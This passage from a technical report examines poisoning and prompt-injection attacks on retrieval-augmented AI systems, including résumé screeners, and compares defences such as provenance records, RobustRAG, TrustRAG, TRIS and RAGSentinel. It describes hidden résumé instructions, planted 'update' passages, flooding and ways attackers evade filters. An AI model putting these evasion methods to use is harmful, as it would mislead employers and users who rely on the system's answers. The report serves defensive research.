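The two defences are still worth combining. Render-aware extraction stops the most common real attack, the hidden list of skills, without judging what the text means. Separating instructions from data gives some protection against commands that remain after extraction, either because they were visible or because the extractor missed them.

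### What to do with a flagged applicant

A screening system can remove hidden text from every résumé and score what remains without judging whether the applicant meant to cheat. The applicant then gains nothing from the hidden text, whether or not anyone flags it. Removal also shouldn't lower the score of an honest applicant whose template contained a stray watermark, because no reader was meant to see that text. Genuine image descriptions for screen readers are an exception because they are meant to be read.

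Flags are still useful, since an employer may want to know who tried to manipulate it, but automatic rejection would wrongly exclude some applicants. In the sample that both hireEZ detectors processed, the main one flagged about 128 résumés in every 10,000, and about 18 of those were false alarms. Checking all 128 by hand, at two minutes each, would take a little over four hours, which is worthwhile to avoid wrongly rejecting 18 applicants. The detector makes the checking easier by showing where the suspect text is.

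Barach reports no false alarms, but he tested only 32 clean documents. Even if the true rate were 9%, a sample of that size would produce none about 5% of the time. His clean résumés were also synthetic, so they probably lacked the decorative text and conversion leftovers that cause false alarms in real ones.

His scoring rule could also turn several such leftovers into an accusation. It gives each finding a weight, takes the largest in full, and adds half of each later weight multiplied by the distance still left to 1. Barach intends this to stop weak signals from adding up to a verdict of "malicious", which requires a score of 0.70. It slows them down but doesn't stop them. With an invented weight of 0.3 for each finding, seven findings give

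$$r=1-0.7\times 0.85^{6}\approx 0.74$$

A résumé with seven harmless hidden fragments would then count as malicious. Barach says operators should tune the weights, which he did not calibrate on real applications.

He recommends sending flagged files to a person, with the evidence attached, and never rejecting them automatically. He adds that mistakes will probably affect some applicants more than others, because unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates an applicant can get. The reviewer should see the actual hidden text. A hidden list of skills may be left over from a template, so it makes sense to ask the applicant about it before deciding.

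Reviewing flags and testing defences may also become part of a legal duty in Europe. The EU AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Once the relevant duties apply, Article 15 will require such systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses, including, where appropriate, through measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. Hidden text in a résumé arguably fits that description, since an applicant may submit the document but has no authority to direct its evaluation. The article sets no maximum attack success rate, and its accuracy requirement counts against a defence that blocks injections by rejecting many honest applicants.

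## Source provenance and what it can establish

A plausible false passage gets through both sanitisation and channel separation because it reads like a genuine one, but the operator can still ask where it came from. Provenance is the record of who wrote a document, how it arrived and what has changed since. Few researchers have built defences on it. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, most attacks act first on the stored documents, but only four of the 56 defences do. Two of those four control or verify where documents come from, and the other two trace a wrong answer back to the passages that caused it.

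### What "trusted" can mean

Calling a document trusted can mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A known person wrote it | The author's digital signature | The signer copied the text, or someone stole the key |
| A known person admitted it to the store | Authenticated upload and write permissions | The uploader never read it, or someone stole the account |
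| Nobody has changed it since | Hashes and version history | The original was false |
| The author is competent and honest | A track record, expert review or outside evidence | A good record doesn't guarantee the next document |

No technical measure directly establishes that an author is competent and honest. The other three claims are easier to check, so an operator may be tempted to check those and assume that this one follows.

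A login shows which account uploaded a file, and write permissions limit which accounts can do so, but neither shows who wrote the file. In PromptArmor's Slack example, an employee uploads a stranger's PDF in good faith, and the upload record correctly lists the employee as the uploader.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string that changes if even one letter of the text changes. If the system stores a document's hash at upload and computes it again at retrieval, a mismatch shows that the document has changed. Anyone who can edit the document must not be able to edit the stored hash, or they could replace both.

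An author signs a document by applying a secret key to its hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text, but not that anyone else approved it. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) examines signed records that each contain the hash of an earlier "parent" record. Altering or removing an earlier record breaks the chain as long as the keys stay secret, but anyone entitled to sign can create a new record that points to a public parent without approval from the parent's signer. Similarly, an insider could sign a false "update" that names the real staff handbook as its source.

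RAG systems retrieve chunks, so they need a way to check part of a file, such as a Merkle tree. Software hashes each chunk, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains, which the issuer signs. Checking a chunk takes one neighbouring hash per level, or ten for a file of 1,024 chunks. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) uses such a tree for segments of speech recordings.

Proof-Carrying Answers, one of the four defences in the survey, attaches a signature and a Merkle proof to every retrieved chunk (Liu, Che and Li, 2026, *TrustRAG*). The system may make a claim only if all the chunks supporting it pass the check, and otherwise it declines to answer. The protocol relies on a single signer. If that signer is the operator, the signature shows that the chunk matches the operator's copy, but not who wrote it.

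A hash shows that a document has changed but not how. Version history keeps the earlier text and records which account made each edit and when, so the operator can also restore the last good version. *MutMem* (2026), a design for the long-term memory of AI agents, combines several of these checks. Before releasing a stored item, it verifies the signature, content hash and current version, and checks the signing certificate for revocation. If it can't verify the evidence, it withholds the item.

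### One chunk from upload to answer

Suppose an HR manager uploads a warehouse job description that requires applicants to hold a forklift licence. The system records her account, the time, the version number and the file's hash. It then splits the text into chunks and labels each one with this record.

The encoder computes the embedding from a chunk's words alone, and the index stores its source label in separate fields. When a recruiter asks whether an applicant meets the requirements, the search returns one chunk from the job description and one from the applicant's résumé. The software writes "employer's job description, version 3" in front of the first and "applicant's own statement" in front of the second. The model can then answer that the job requires a licence and that the applicant says she has one. A retrieval log records the question and each chunk's identity and version. OWASP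 recommends keeping such logs in a form nobody can alter.

The labels would help against Mu and colleagues' changed-requirements attack, because text presented as the employer's would be labelled as the applicant's. The model might still treat it as the employer's, so a safer design would take requirements only from chunks with the employer's label.

A label can disappear at several points along this path:

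- **Splitting.** The author's name stands at the top of the file, and only the first chunk keeps it.
- **Prompt assembly.** The index holds the label, but the software passes only the text to the model.
- **Summarising.** A graph system merges claims from many documents into one summary, which no longer has a single source.
- **Answering.** The model omits the source or cites the wrong one, as Slack AI did when it cited only the user's private channel.
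- **Reuse.** An employee saves the answer as a report, and the system labels the report with the employee's name.

Saving generated answers back into the knowledge base does the most harm because it replaces a weak source label with a stronger one. A stranger's claim is stored again as a colleague's document, with a valid upload record and a matching hash. To prevent this, the system would have to mark saved answers as machine-written and keep the source labels of the passages used to generate them.

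### Trust as a weight in ranking

An operator can use labels to change which passages reach the model. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, rank each passage by

$$\text{score}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{relevance}+\alpha\times\text{reliability}$$

where reliability belongs to the source and α sets how much it counts. Suppose a planted passage has a relevance of 0.95 and comes from a source with a reliability of 0.1, while an honest passage has 0.80 and 0.9. With α = 0.1 the planted passage wins, by 0.865 to 0.81. With α = 0.3 it loses, by 0.695 to 0.83. The order changes at about 0.16.

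A source's reliability score rises when it contributes to an answer that users mark as correct, and falls when the answer is wrong. The researchers tested this with six sources of Wikipedia text, after replacing different proportions of the correct answers with wrong ones. They report a 10.7% improvement over a centralised system using similarly unreliable data. The errors in those sources were random, but an attacker can choose which answers to falsify. A source that has gained one point for each of 200 correct answers loses only one point for its first wrong answer. People who can submit false feedback can also raise or lower the scores.

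*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses trust to decide how often the model reads a document. For a list of 50 search results, the system draws two documents at random in each of 20 rounds, and the model answers from those two. Each document is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it. The system then relies on the largest group of answers that don't contradict one another.

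The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions when one document contained a prompt injection. The second column follows from the selection rule.

| Rank of the injected document | Chance that the system ever draws it | Accuracy, ordinary RAG | Accuracy, ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| 1 | 98.6% | 30.2% | 60.8% |
| 25 | 27.5% | 55.2% | 67.4% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

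The perfect result at rank 50 mostly means the model never read the injected document. The result at rank 1 is a better test, and the system lost about eight points there, compared with 35 for ordinary RAG.

Shen and colleagues treat a high search rank as a sign of reliability because web search engines have two decades of defenses against manipulation. That reasoning doesn't apply to an ordinary knowledge base, which ranks passages by similarity to the question. PoisonedRAG's passages open with the question, so they would tend to get the highest weights. Shen and colleagues' method also accepts weights from other sources, such as citation counts, and an operator could supply ones based on provenance. The experiments used weights based on rank, so they don't show how well provenance weights would work.

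Other designs decide whether to trust a document before it enters the store. In D-RAG, another of the survey's four defences, experts in a field vote on each proposed document. The protocol hides the proposer's identity and the individual votes to reduce bias. Liu, Che and Li's TrustRAG (unrelated to the clustering defence of the same name) turns a committee's hidden votes into a score that later searches reuse. Both systems keep records on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties maintain jointly so that nobody can quietly alter an entry. This protects the record of the vote, but the experts can still be wrong. Liu, Che and Li state that a high score means the committee endorsed the document, not that the document is true.

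### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If a planted passage gets through anyway, the operator has to find it among perhaps millions, and ordinary citations are an unreliable way to do so. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked the model which passages it had used for a wrong answer. The model failed to identify 17% to 33% of PoisonedRAG's planted passages, depending on the question set and the version of the attack.

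Their own system, RAGForensics, starts when a user reports a question and its wrong answer. It retrieves the top-k passages for the question and shows them one at a time to a language model, which judges whether each passage leads towards the reported answer. The system removes the passages that do and searches again, until it has found k harmless ones. With k = 5 and seven planted passages, the first search might return five planted passages and the second the other two along with three harmless ones. The process would stop after a third search, which would return only harmless passages.

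The researchers tested RAGForensics on three attacks and three question sets, with 50 reported errors for each combination. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the legitimate ones it checked. Attackers who knew the method added either a sentence claiming that the passage supported the correct answer or the correct answer itself. Against these attacks, RAGForensics missed at most 4.7% of the planted passages.

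RAGForensics instructs its judging model to ignore whether the reported answer is true, so it finds passages that support the answer whether their authors lied, made an honest mistake or were right. If someone falsely reports a correct answer as wrong, the system could remove the legitimate passages that support it. An operator should therefore quarantine flagged passages until a person has checked them. The method also can't trace attacks meant to cause random errors instead of one chosen answer.

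In a later study led by two of the same researchers, *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) report that RAGForensics also fails when attackers disguise the connection between a passage and the answer. Their method, RAGOrigin, averages three signals for each passage: its similarity to the question, how well a language model can predict the question from it, and how likely the passage makes the wrong answer. It then splits the passages into high- and low-scoring groups and treats the high-scoring group as poisoned.

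RAGOrigin also searches below the top-k, because planted passages that ranked too low to be retrieved could cause the same error after the operator removes the others. It gives the model successive blocks of k passages and stops when half the blocks tested so far do not produce the wrong answer. If the ten highest-ranked passages are the planted ones and k is 5, it examines 20 passages.

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin both need someone to notice the error first. TRACE, the token-influence method that Chen, Chen and colleagues released in June 2026, runs before the system answers. For each token in a retrieved passage, it computes

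$$\text{influence}(x_i)=\big\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P_\theta(y\mid x_{1:n})\big\rVert_2$$

where x<sub>i</sub> is the token's embedding and y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". The value measures how strongly a small change in the token would affect the probability of that phrase. TRACE collects the most influential words that recur across several passages, then repeats the calculation with each of them in place of y. If influential words still recur, it raises an alert. Those words often reveal the attacker's target answer, which helps a person find the passages responsible.

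At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of poisoned retrievals on three small open models, compared with 85% to 99% for RAGForensics on the same models. It took 1 to 9 seconds per question, and RAGForensics took 5 to 17. The comparison doesn't include false alarms, which are TRACE's main problem. At a more balanced setting, it detected 88% of poisoned retrievals but flagged 13% of clean ones. If ten of 10,000 questions had poisoned retrievals, TRACE would catch about nine and raise about 1,315 false alarms. The researchers therefore recommend it for first-stage screening, not for blocking answers automatically.

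This method can flag agreement among legitimate passages as poisoning. In 17 retrievals where at least three legitimate passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%. The method may also miss a single planted passage because there is no repetition to detect. The operator also needs access to the model's internal gradients, which providers of rented models don't normally offer.

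Provenance records help an investigator follow up on a planted passage. The upload record shows what else the same account added, and the retrieval log shows which answers used the passage. The operator also has to remove the original file, or the next indexing run may restore the passage.

### A résumé with a perfect record

An applicant signs in to an employer's portal and uploads a résumé she wrote herself. The system records who wrote it and who admitted it, and the hash confirms that nobody has changed it. None of this makes her claim to hold a forklift licence more credible, since she still has a motive to mislead.

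Trust weights don't help much, because nearly every résumé in the store has the same kind of provenance record. A third party's signature can help. If the licensing authority signs a statement that an applicant holds a licence, the employer can check the claim without relying on the applicant's honesty. But few lines in a résumé have such an issuer, and claims like "works well under pressure" have none.

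Labels can still limit the damage. When a recruiter asks about one candidate, the system can restrict the search to that person's file and the employer's own documents, so text in a rival's résumé never enters the prompt. This restriction doesn't work for questions about the whole candidate pool, since the system has to read everyone's files together.

### A trusted account in the wrong hands

An attacker who takes over a manager's account can upload a false policy under her name. The upload is authenticated, the account has permission to write, and the hash matches because the system computed it from the false text. If the attacker can also use her signing key, the signature is valid. The label names the manager, but it establishes only that someone used her account.

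Trust weighting makes this attack worse. In the ranking example above, with α at 0.3, the planted passage scored 0.695 and ranked below a passage that scored 0.83. If the planted passage came from an account with a reliability of 0.9, it would score 0.935 and rank higher. Accounts whose documents carry the most weight need the strongest protection, such as a signing key on a separate device or a second person's approval for each change. Committee approval also helps, because a thief with one account has only one vote.

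Good records make recovery easier. If the attacker controlled the account from Tuesday to Friday, the operator can withdraw everything the account added on those days and keep the manager's earlier work. This requires upload times from the operator's own server, because an attacker could backdate a time set on the manager's computer. A dishonest employee is harder to deal with, since there may be no clear date when the documents became unreliable.

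### Correct newcomers

Trust weighting can also make results worse when nobody is attacking, because it penalizes a new source even where that source is right and an established one is wrong. Lu, Tang and colleagues rescale reliability so that the lowest-scoring source gets 0 and the highest gets 1, even if their records differ only slightly. Suppose the new source scores lowest and the established one highest, and their passages have relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.8 respectively. The new source's passage then ranks lower whenever α exceeds about 0.09.

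The newcomer may also have few chances to improve its score. The system samples sources to search in proportion to how useful they have been, so if five established sources have a usefulness of 10 each and the newcomer has 1, the newcomer gets about 2% of the draws. ReliabilityRAG may likewise discard a correct passage that contradicts an established majority, because the passage looks like an attack.

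An operator can soften this by treating an unknown source differently from one with a bad record, for example by reserving one place in the top-k for new sources. D-RAG's blind vote also helps, because the experts can't reject a document merely for having an unfamiliar author. But an attacker can also register as a new source and compete for the reserved place, because nothing in the upload record distinguishes the attacker from an honest newcomer.

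How much a system should favour new sources depends on the subject. Only the company can issue its refund policy, so a system can safely ignore anyone else's version. News about a product defect may come first from a source with no track record, so when sources disagree about a defect, it would be better to show both and say that they conflict than to choose one by weight. For the company's own documents, version history can identify the current text. CorruptRAG and KEPo both rely on passages that present a false answer as an update, and a system that accepts updates only from the document's owner would not accept these passages as updates.

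## Retrieval designs that tolerate some poisoned passages

A false policy uploaded from a manager's stolen account can pass every provenance check, so operators have to expect some planted passages to reach the model. Some retrieval designs try to stop a few bad passages from deciding the answer. One family removes retrieved passages that are outliers or that agree suspiciously closely with each other, and the model answers from the rest. The other has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. Most of these designs rely on an honest majority, meaning that the attacker wrote fewer than half of the retrieved passages.

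### One answer per passage

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the second approach with a system called RobustRAG. In ordinary RAG, all the passages share one prompt, so a single planted passage can change how the model interprets the others. RobustRAG shows the model one passage at a time, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer generated from it.

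The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages for a multiple-choice question. Seven lead the model to answer A, one leads it to answer B, and the model abstains on the two that don't address the question. An attacker who wants B does the most damage by replacing passages that support A.

| Passages replaced | Votes for A | Votes for B | Abstentions |
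|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Two | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Three | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Each replacement takes a vote from A and gives one to B. With a votes for A and b for B, A therefore keeps its lead after r replacements if

$$a-r>b+r,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r<\frac{a-b}{2}$$

Here the limit is 3, so A survives any two replacements, whatever the attacker writes in them.

An attacker who can only add passages is weaker, because new passages push out the lowest-ranked ones. If those are the B passage and the two abstentions, three additions leave A ahead by 7 to 3, and the attacker needs five to tie. Xiang and colleagues mainly study this attacker. Under their voting rule, A is safe if its lead among the remaining honest passages is larger than the number of planted ones.

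Most questions are open-ended, and a simple vote would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts the answers that contain each one. It discards keywords whose count is below a threshold and asks the model to answer from the remaining keywords, without the passages. Repeating a word many times in one planted passage doesn't help the attacker, because each answer can add only one to a keyword's count.

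Keywords lose too much information when the answer is a paragraph, so RobustRAG instead has the model read each passage separately, adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, and picks the token with the highest total. Each passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, so if the leading token is 4.5 ahead among the clean passages, one planted passage can reduce the lead to 3.5 at worst. When the lead is small, the system can use the token that the model would have chosen without any documents.

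### What the RobustRAG certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that no attacker within stated limits can push the quality of an answer below a certain level. Testing known attacks cannot establish this, since a better attack may come later. For keywords, the proof works by listing everything the attacker could achieve. Take nine honest answers, one planted passage and a threshold of three:

- "Everest" appears in seven honest answers, so it always survives.
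- "Fuji" appears in none. The attacker can raise its count to one, so it never survives.
- "Nepal" appears in two, so the attacker decides whether it survives.

The model can therefore receive one of only two possible keyword lists, one with "Nepal" and one without. If it answers correctly from both, the question counts as certified. The number of possible lists doubles with each borderline keyword. When there are too many lists to check, for example with more than 15 borderline keywords, Xiang and colleagues count the question as uncertified.

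On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. It had certificates for 38%, meaning those answers would provably stay correct if an attacker planted one of the ten passages. For another 33%, RobustRAG was right but an attacker might have been able to change the answer. Ordinary RAG had no certificates. RobustRAG also reduced the success rates of PoisonedRAG and prompt injection attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

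The certificate is unusually strong because it holds even if the attacker knows the questions, the model's parameters and every setting of the defence, and it covers planted instructions as well as false claims. Its main assumption is a limit on the number of planted passages, so a certificate for one gives no assurance against two. RobustRAG does not limit how many documents someone can add to the knowledge base.

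Certified accuracy is also measured on a test set, because computing it requires the honest passages and the correct answers. For a live query, an operator can still use the vote to check whether planted passages could have changed the result. If ten passages give A seven votes and B one, and at most two of them are planted, the ten passages retrieved without the attack would have given A at least five votes and B at most three, so the attack did not change the result. This doesn't establish that A is true, since honest passages can be wrong.

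Answering from each passage separately lowers accuracy when a question needs facts from several documents. To say where a film's director studied, the model may need one passage that names the director and another that names the university. RobustRAG can put neighbouring passages in small groups, but the larger the groups, the larger the share of votes one planted passage can corrupt. With ten passages, it can corrupt one of five votes if they are grouped in pairs, and one of two if they are in groups of five.

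### Filtering for suspicious agreement

Filtering takes less compute because the model can read the surviving passages together. Passages written to give the same false answer tend to have similar embeddings, so *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides the retrieved passages into two clusters and removes a cluster that is suspiciously tight. A check for shared wording stops it from removing a cluster that contains one planted passage and several legitimate ones.

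In a second stage, the model writes down information from its training that is relevant to the question. It compares this with the remaining passages, discards conflicting or irrelevant material, and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions (NQ), with Llama 3.1 8B as the model.

| Share of planted passages | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
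|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 73 | 93 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 27 | 46 | 63 | 75 | 83 |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 50 | 2 | 3 | 19 | 6 |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Clustering alone does worst when 20% of the passages are planted, because that is a single passage, with no other planted passage to cluster with. RobustRAG often fails at 40%, before planted passages are a majority of those retrieved. Planted passages need a majority only among the passages that answer the question. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that roughly 70% of retrieved documents don't directly contain the answer, and if only three of ten passages do, three planted ones are enough for a tie.

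In the last column, every retrieved passage is planted, so filtering cannot explain how TrustRAG answered 83% of the NQ questions correctly. The model must have supplied those answers largely from memory, yet it scored only 70% without any retrieval. The gap is larger on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 67% with only planted passages and 38% with no retrieval. Asking the model to write down its knowledge first may have helped it remember more, or some planted passages may have mentioned the correct answer.

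A system that reads private files cannot fall back on what the model learned in training. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested TrustRAG under this condition with NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events. Without any attack, TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79%. Changing the clustering threshold did not solve the problem. TrustRAG was still the strongest defence in the paper against its new attack, so an operator who compared defences only by attack success rate might choose it and lose four-fifths of the correct answers.

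### Three filters in one

TRIS, the defence by Munir and colleagues, normally retrieves 50 passages and can apply three checks:

1. A second encoder embeds the passages again, and the system keeps the largest of three clusters.
2. A text comparison removes passages whose first 20 tokens closely match the question.
3. A language model answers from memory and removes passages that strongly contradict its answer, unless they contain evidence of a genuine update.

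The table shows attack success rates on NQ. In the first attack, the planted passages open with the question. In the second, HotFlip optimises their openings for the retriever.

| Checks in use | Question repeated | Optimised opening | Added time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% | – |
| Clusters | 33% | 57% | 13 ms |
| Opening words | 4% | about 71% | 8 ms |
| Clusters and opening words | 3% | 53% | 12 ms |
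| Clusters and model's memory | 11% | 27.8% | 2.3 s |
| All three | 9% | 27.8% | 15.2 s |

Most of the success against the first attack comes from comparing opening words. This check detects PoisonedRAG's practice of starting each passage with the question, which an attacker can avoid. When Munir and colleagues paraphrased the question instead, an average of 4.97 of the five planted passages still reached the top 50, and the check removed almost none of them. With only the first two checks, the attack then succeeded for 32% of questions. Adding the third lowered this to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but took 16 to 19 seconds more per question.

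The second encoder was meant to place planted passages differently from the retriever the attacker had targeted. Replacing it with the retriever's own encoder made no significant difference: attack success was 33% with the retriever's encoder and 32% with the second one. Munir and colleagues report this result even though it counts against their design, and they offer no formal guarantee.

TRIS also needs a large retrieved set. With five passages, its clusters were unreliable and the attack succeeded for 85% to 93% of questions. With ten or more, the rate was 3% to 4%. Many RAG systems retrieve about five passages, so they would have to retrieve more to use TRIS.

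### Finding the outlier

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) flags passages that depart from the majority, whereas TrustRAG flags passages that agree too closely. It builds partly on techniques from distributed machine learning for combining updates from many computers when a minority may be malicious. It examines each passage separately only to decide which ones to keep, and the answering model still reads the remaining passages together.

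RAGSentinel uses a separate encoder to read the question alone, then the question with each passage. It uses the difference between the two internal states, called the passage's shift, as a sign of what the passage claims. It subtracts the average shift to remove the shared topic, then finds the geometric median of the results, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A minority of extreme values can't move this point far. RAGSentinel scores each passage by its distance from the median and from its nearest neighbours, then keeps the best-scoring half.

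Quan and colleagues tested it with one planted passage among ten. Each cell gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy without an attack, then PoisonedRAG's success rate against it, both in per cent.

| Method | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 78 / 38 | 76 / 51 | 86 / 32 |
| RobustRAG | 67 / 6 | 55 / 23 | 79 / 6 |
| TrustRAG | 81 / 9 | 71 / 19 | 89 / 8 |
| RAGSentinel | 71 / 3 | 61 / 6 | 72 / 5 |

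RAGSentinel had the lowest attack success rates, but it reduced accuracy by 7, 15 and 14 points when there was no attack. The paper calls the loss negligible and cites Mistral 7B on MS-MARCO, where accuracy did not fall. On MS-MARCO with Llama, RobustRAG allowed one more attack in a hundred than RAGSentinel and answered seven more questions correctly.

The paper also proves that RAGSentinel removes every planted passage under three assumptions. The planted passages must be a minority, the others must have similar shifts, and every planted passage's shift must be well separated from all of theirs. These assumptions are much more restrictive than RobustRAG's because they limit how the encoder can represent the planted text. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that not every false document will be separated this way.

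The arithmetic shows how demanding the conditions are. After the system subtracts the average, the ten shifts sum to zero. With one planted passage, whose shift is z<sub>p</sub>, the average of the nine honest shifts must therefore have length ‖z<sub>p</sub>‖/9. The theorem requires this length to exceed 10/8 of Δ, the largest distance between any two honest shifts:

$$\frac{\lVert z_p\rVert}{9}>\frac{10}{10-2}\,\Delta\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lVert z_p\rVert>11.25\,\Delta$$

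RAGSentinel's theorem requires the planted passage to lie more than 11 times as far from the centre as the two most different honest passages lie from each other. Search results that include a few off-topic passages would rarely meet this condition, so the theorem mostly doesn't explain the low attack success rates found in RAGSentinel's experiments.

### Informed attackers and running costs

Filters often assume that planted text looks unusual or forms a separate group, which Xu and colleagues see as a general weakness. Newer attacks use fluent text that fits the rest of the knowledge base. An attacker who knows the filter can also write text to evade it, as the paraphrasing test on TRIS shows.

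Munir and colleagues did not test attackers who know which encoder TRIS uses or where its thresholds lie. Quan and colleagues tried three attacks designed around parts of RAGSentinel, and these raised the attack success rate on HotpotQA from about 8% to at most 11%. Those attackers knew the method but could not query its encoder. Quan and colleagues did not test an attacker who guesses the encoder and practices on a copy, which is possible because the default, BGE-M3, is free for anyone to download.

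To test TrustRAG, Zhou and colleagues varied the style and reasoning of the planted passages so they would cluster less. The attack succeeded on at most 9% of NQ questions with a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. The model's own knowledge may explain much of this low rate too, since it answered 70% of these questions without documents.

RobustRAG is the best defense against informed attackers because its proof assumes such an attacker, but it needs a model call for each passage and another to combine the results. Zhou and colleagues measured 11 calls per question and about 12 times the running time of ordinary RAG, compared with three calls and about twice the time for TrustRAG. Running RobustRAG's calls in parallel would shorten the wait without reducing the computation. In Quan and colleagues' tests on NQ, RobustRAG took 3.15 seconds per question, RAGSentinel 0.99 and ordinary RAG 0.49.

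Comparisons between these defences depend heavily on their settings. In the main TRIS experiment, RobustRAG answered only 5% of HotpotQA questions correctly under attack. With a better threshold, it answered 66.7% correctly and attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time, both better than TRIS. But that rerun had only 30 questions, and RobustRAG's original setting scored 53.3% in it rather than 5%, a difference Munir and colleagues could not explain. They also describe TrustRAG as using a learned trust score, although the original TrustRAG needs no training, so their version may differ from it.

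### Four architectures and one planted passage

Changing how a system gathers and reads evidence can also limit the effect of a planted passage, even without a dedicated defence. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) compared four systems, all using GPT-5-mini, on 921 questions from NQ with a knowledge base of about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages.

Vanilla RAG puts ten passages in one prompt. Agentic RAG lets the model search repeatedly and decide when it has enough evidence. MADAM-RAG gives each of ten passages to a separate agent, has the agents debate, and combines their answers. The Recursive Language Model (RLM) receives every passage (typically about 2,600) from the relevant Wikipedia articles and writes code to examine them in parts.

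Korn planted one passage per question, using the rewritten version of CorruptRAG, which describes the correct answer as outdated. The search returned the planted passage almost every time. The attack success column covers only questions the system answered correctly without an attack, while the wrong-answer column covers all 921 questions.

| System | Accuracy without attack | Attack success | Wrong answers under attack | Median time |
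|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RAG | 92.0% | 81.9% | 668 | 6.4 s |
| Agentic RAG | 92.4% | 43.8% | 270 | 11.0 s |
| MADAM-RAG | 56.6% | 45.5% | 14 | – |
| RLM | 91.5% | 24.4% | 269 | 79.5 s |

The two measures of failure rank the systems differently. Korn counted an attack as successful if the response contained the attacker's answer and did not settle on the correct one, which includes hedged responses that offer both answers. MADAM-RAG gave only 14 clearly wrong answers, so nearly all the successful attacks on it must have produced hedged responses. Agentic RAG and the RLM gave wrong answers almost equally often, but the RLM hedged less and was right more often, for about 69% of questions compared with 52%.

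For a recruiter, a response that mentions both possibilities is much less harmful than a confident falsehood, but it can also be useless. Korn's version of MADAM-RAG failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even without an attack. That version differed from the original in its model and in what the agents received between rounds, so the result is weak evidence about debate in general.

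Korn offers two explanations for the RLM's resistance. One planted passage among 2,600 may carry less weight than one among ten, or examining the passages in parts may help the model compare them. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the RLM always had more evidence. When a plainly written false passage reached the system, it succeeded on 14.9% of the questions agentic RAG could otherwise answer. The equivalent rates were 16.1% for the RLM and 49.3% for vanilla RAG. Agentic RAG had its low rate without thousands of passages, which suggests that dilution is not necessary for resisting simple falsehoods.

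CorruptRAG's persuasive wording matters more against some systems than others. Among questions where the search returned both kinds of planted passage, it raised attack success by 32.2 percentage points for vanilla RAG, 30.2 for agentic RAG and 8.2 for the RLM. It made no measurable difference to MADAM-RAG. When agentic RAG gave a wrong answer, it repeated phrases such as "outdated" or "latest data" 63% of the time, compared with 34% for vanilla RAG. Searching again apparently helps little once the model treats other sources as out of date.

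Korn conducted and funded the study alone, and its code and data are public. It covers one model, one question set and attacks that were not adapted to the four systems. Korn also kept only questions for which the first ten results included a correct source, so every system had correct evidence available. A language model judged the responses, and it agreed with human labels on 86.5% of a sample of 384. The gap between vanilla RAG and the other systems is far too large for judging errors to explain, but smaller differences are less certain.

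### When the honest passages cannot win

A company's parental leave policy may appear in only one document. If the system retrieves it with nine unrelated passages, the vote is 1 to 0 with nine abstentions, and a single planted passage makes it a tie. Xiang and colleagues don't try to protect such questions, because a person with only those passages couldn't tell which answer was right either. An outlier filter may even remove the policy because it differs from the other nine passages.

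An attacker can flood a topic with planted passages, and if they fill the top ten results, a vote returns the attacker's answer. In a test of 25 questions, TRIS held attack success at 4% with up to 20 planted passages, but those passages repeated the question, and the filter could remove each one separately. Clustering can detect a flood of similar text, but it may also remove genuine copies of a policy that different departments have saved. An operator can delete duplicates before indexing and can also limit how many passages one account contributes to an answer, so that the attacker needs more accounts.

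Voting across retrieved passages gives the wrong answer when most of them are out of date. Suppose a company extends its refund period from 14 to 30 days, but only one page gives the new period and eight older pages still give the old one. The wrong answer wins 8 to 1, and would still win if three of the older pages were replaced with correct ones. The attack success rate would not count this error because there was no attack. TRIS makes an exception for passages with evidence of a genuine update, but an attacker can fake an update, as CorruptRAG does. The operator should therefore use the version history to remove the older pages before any vote.

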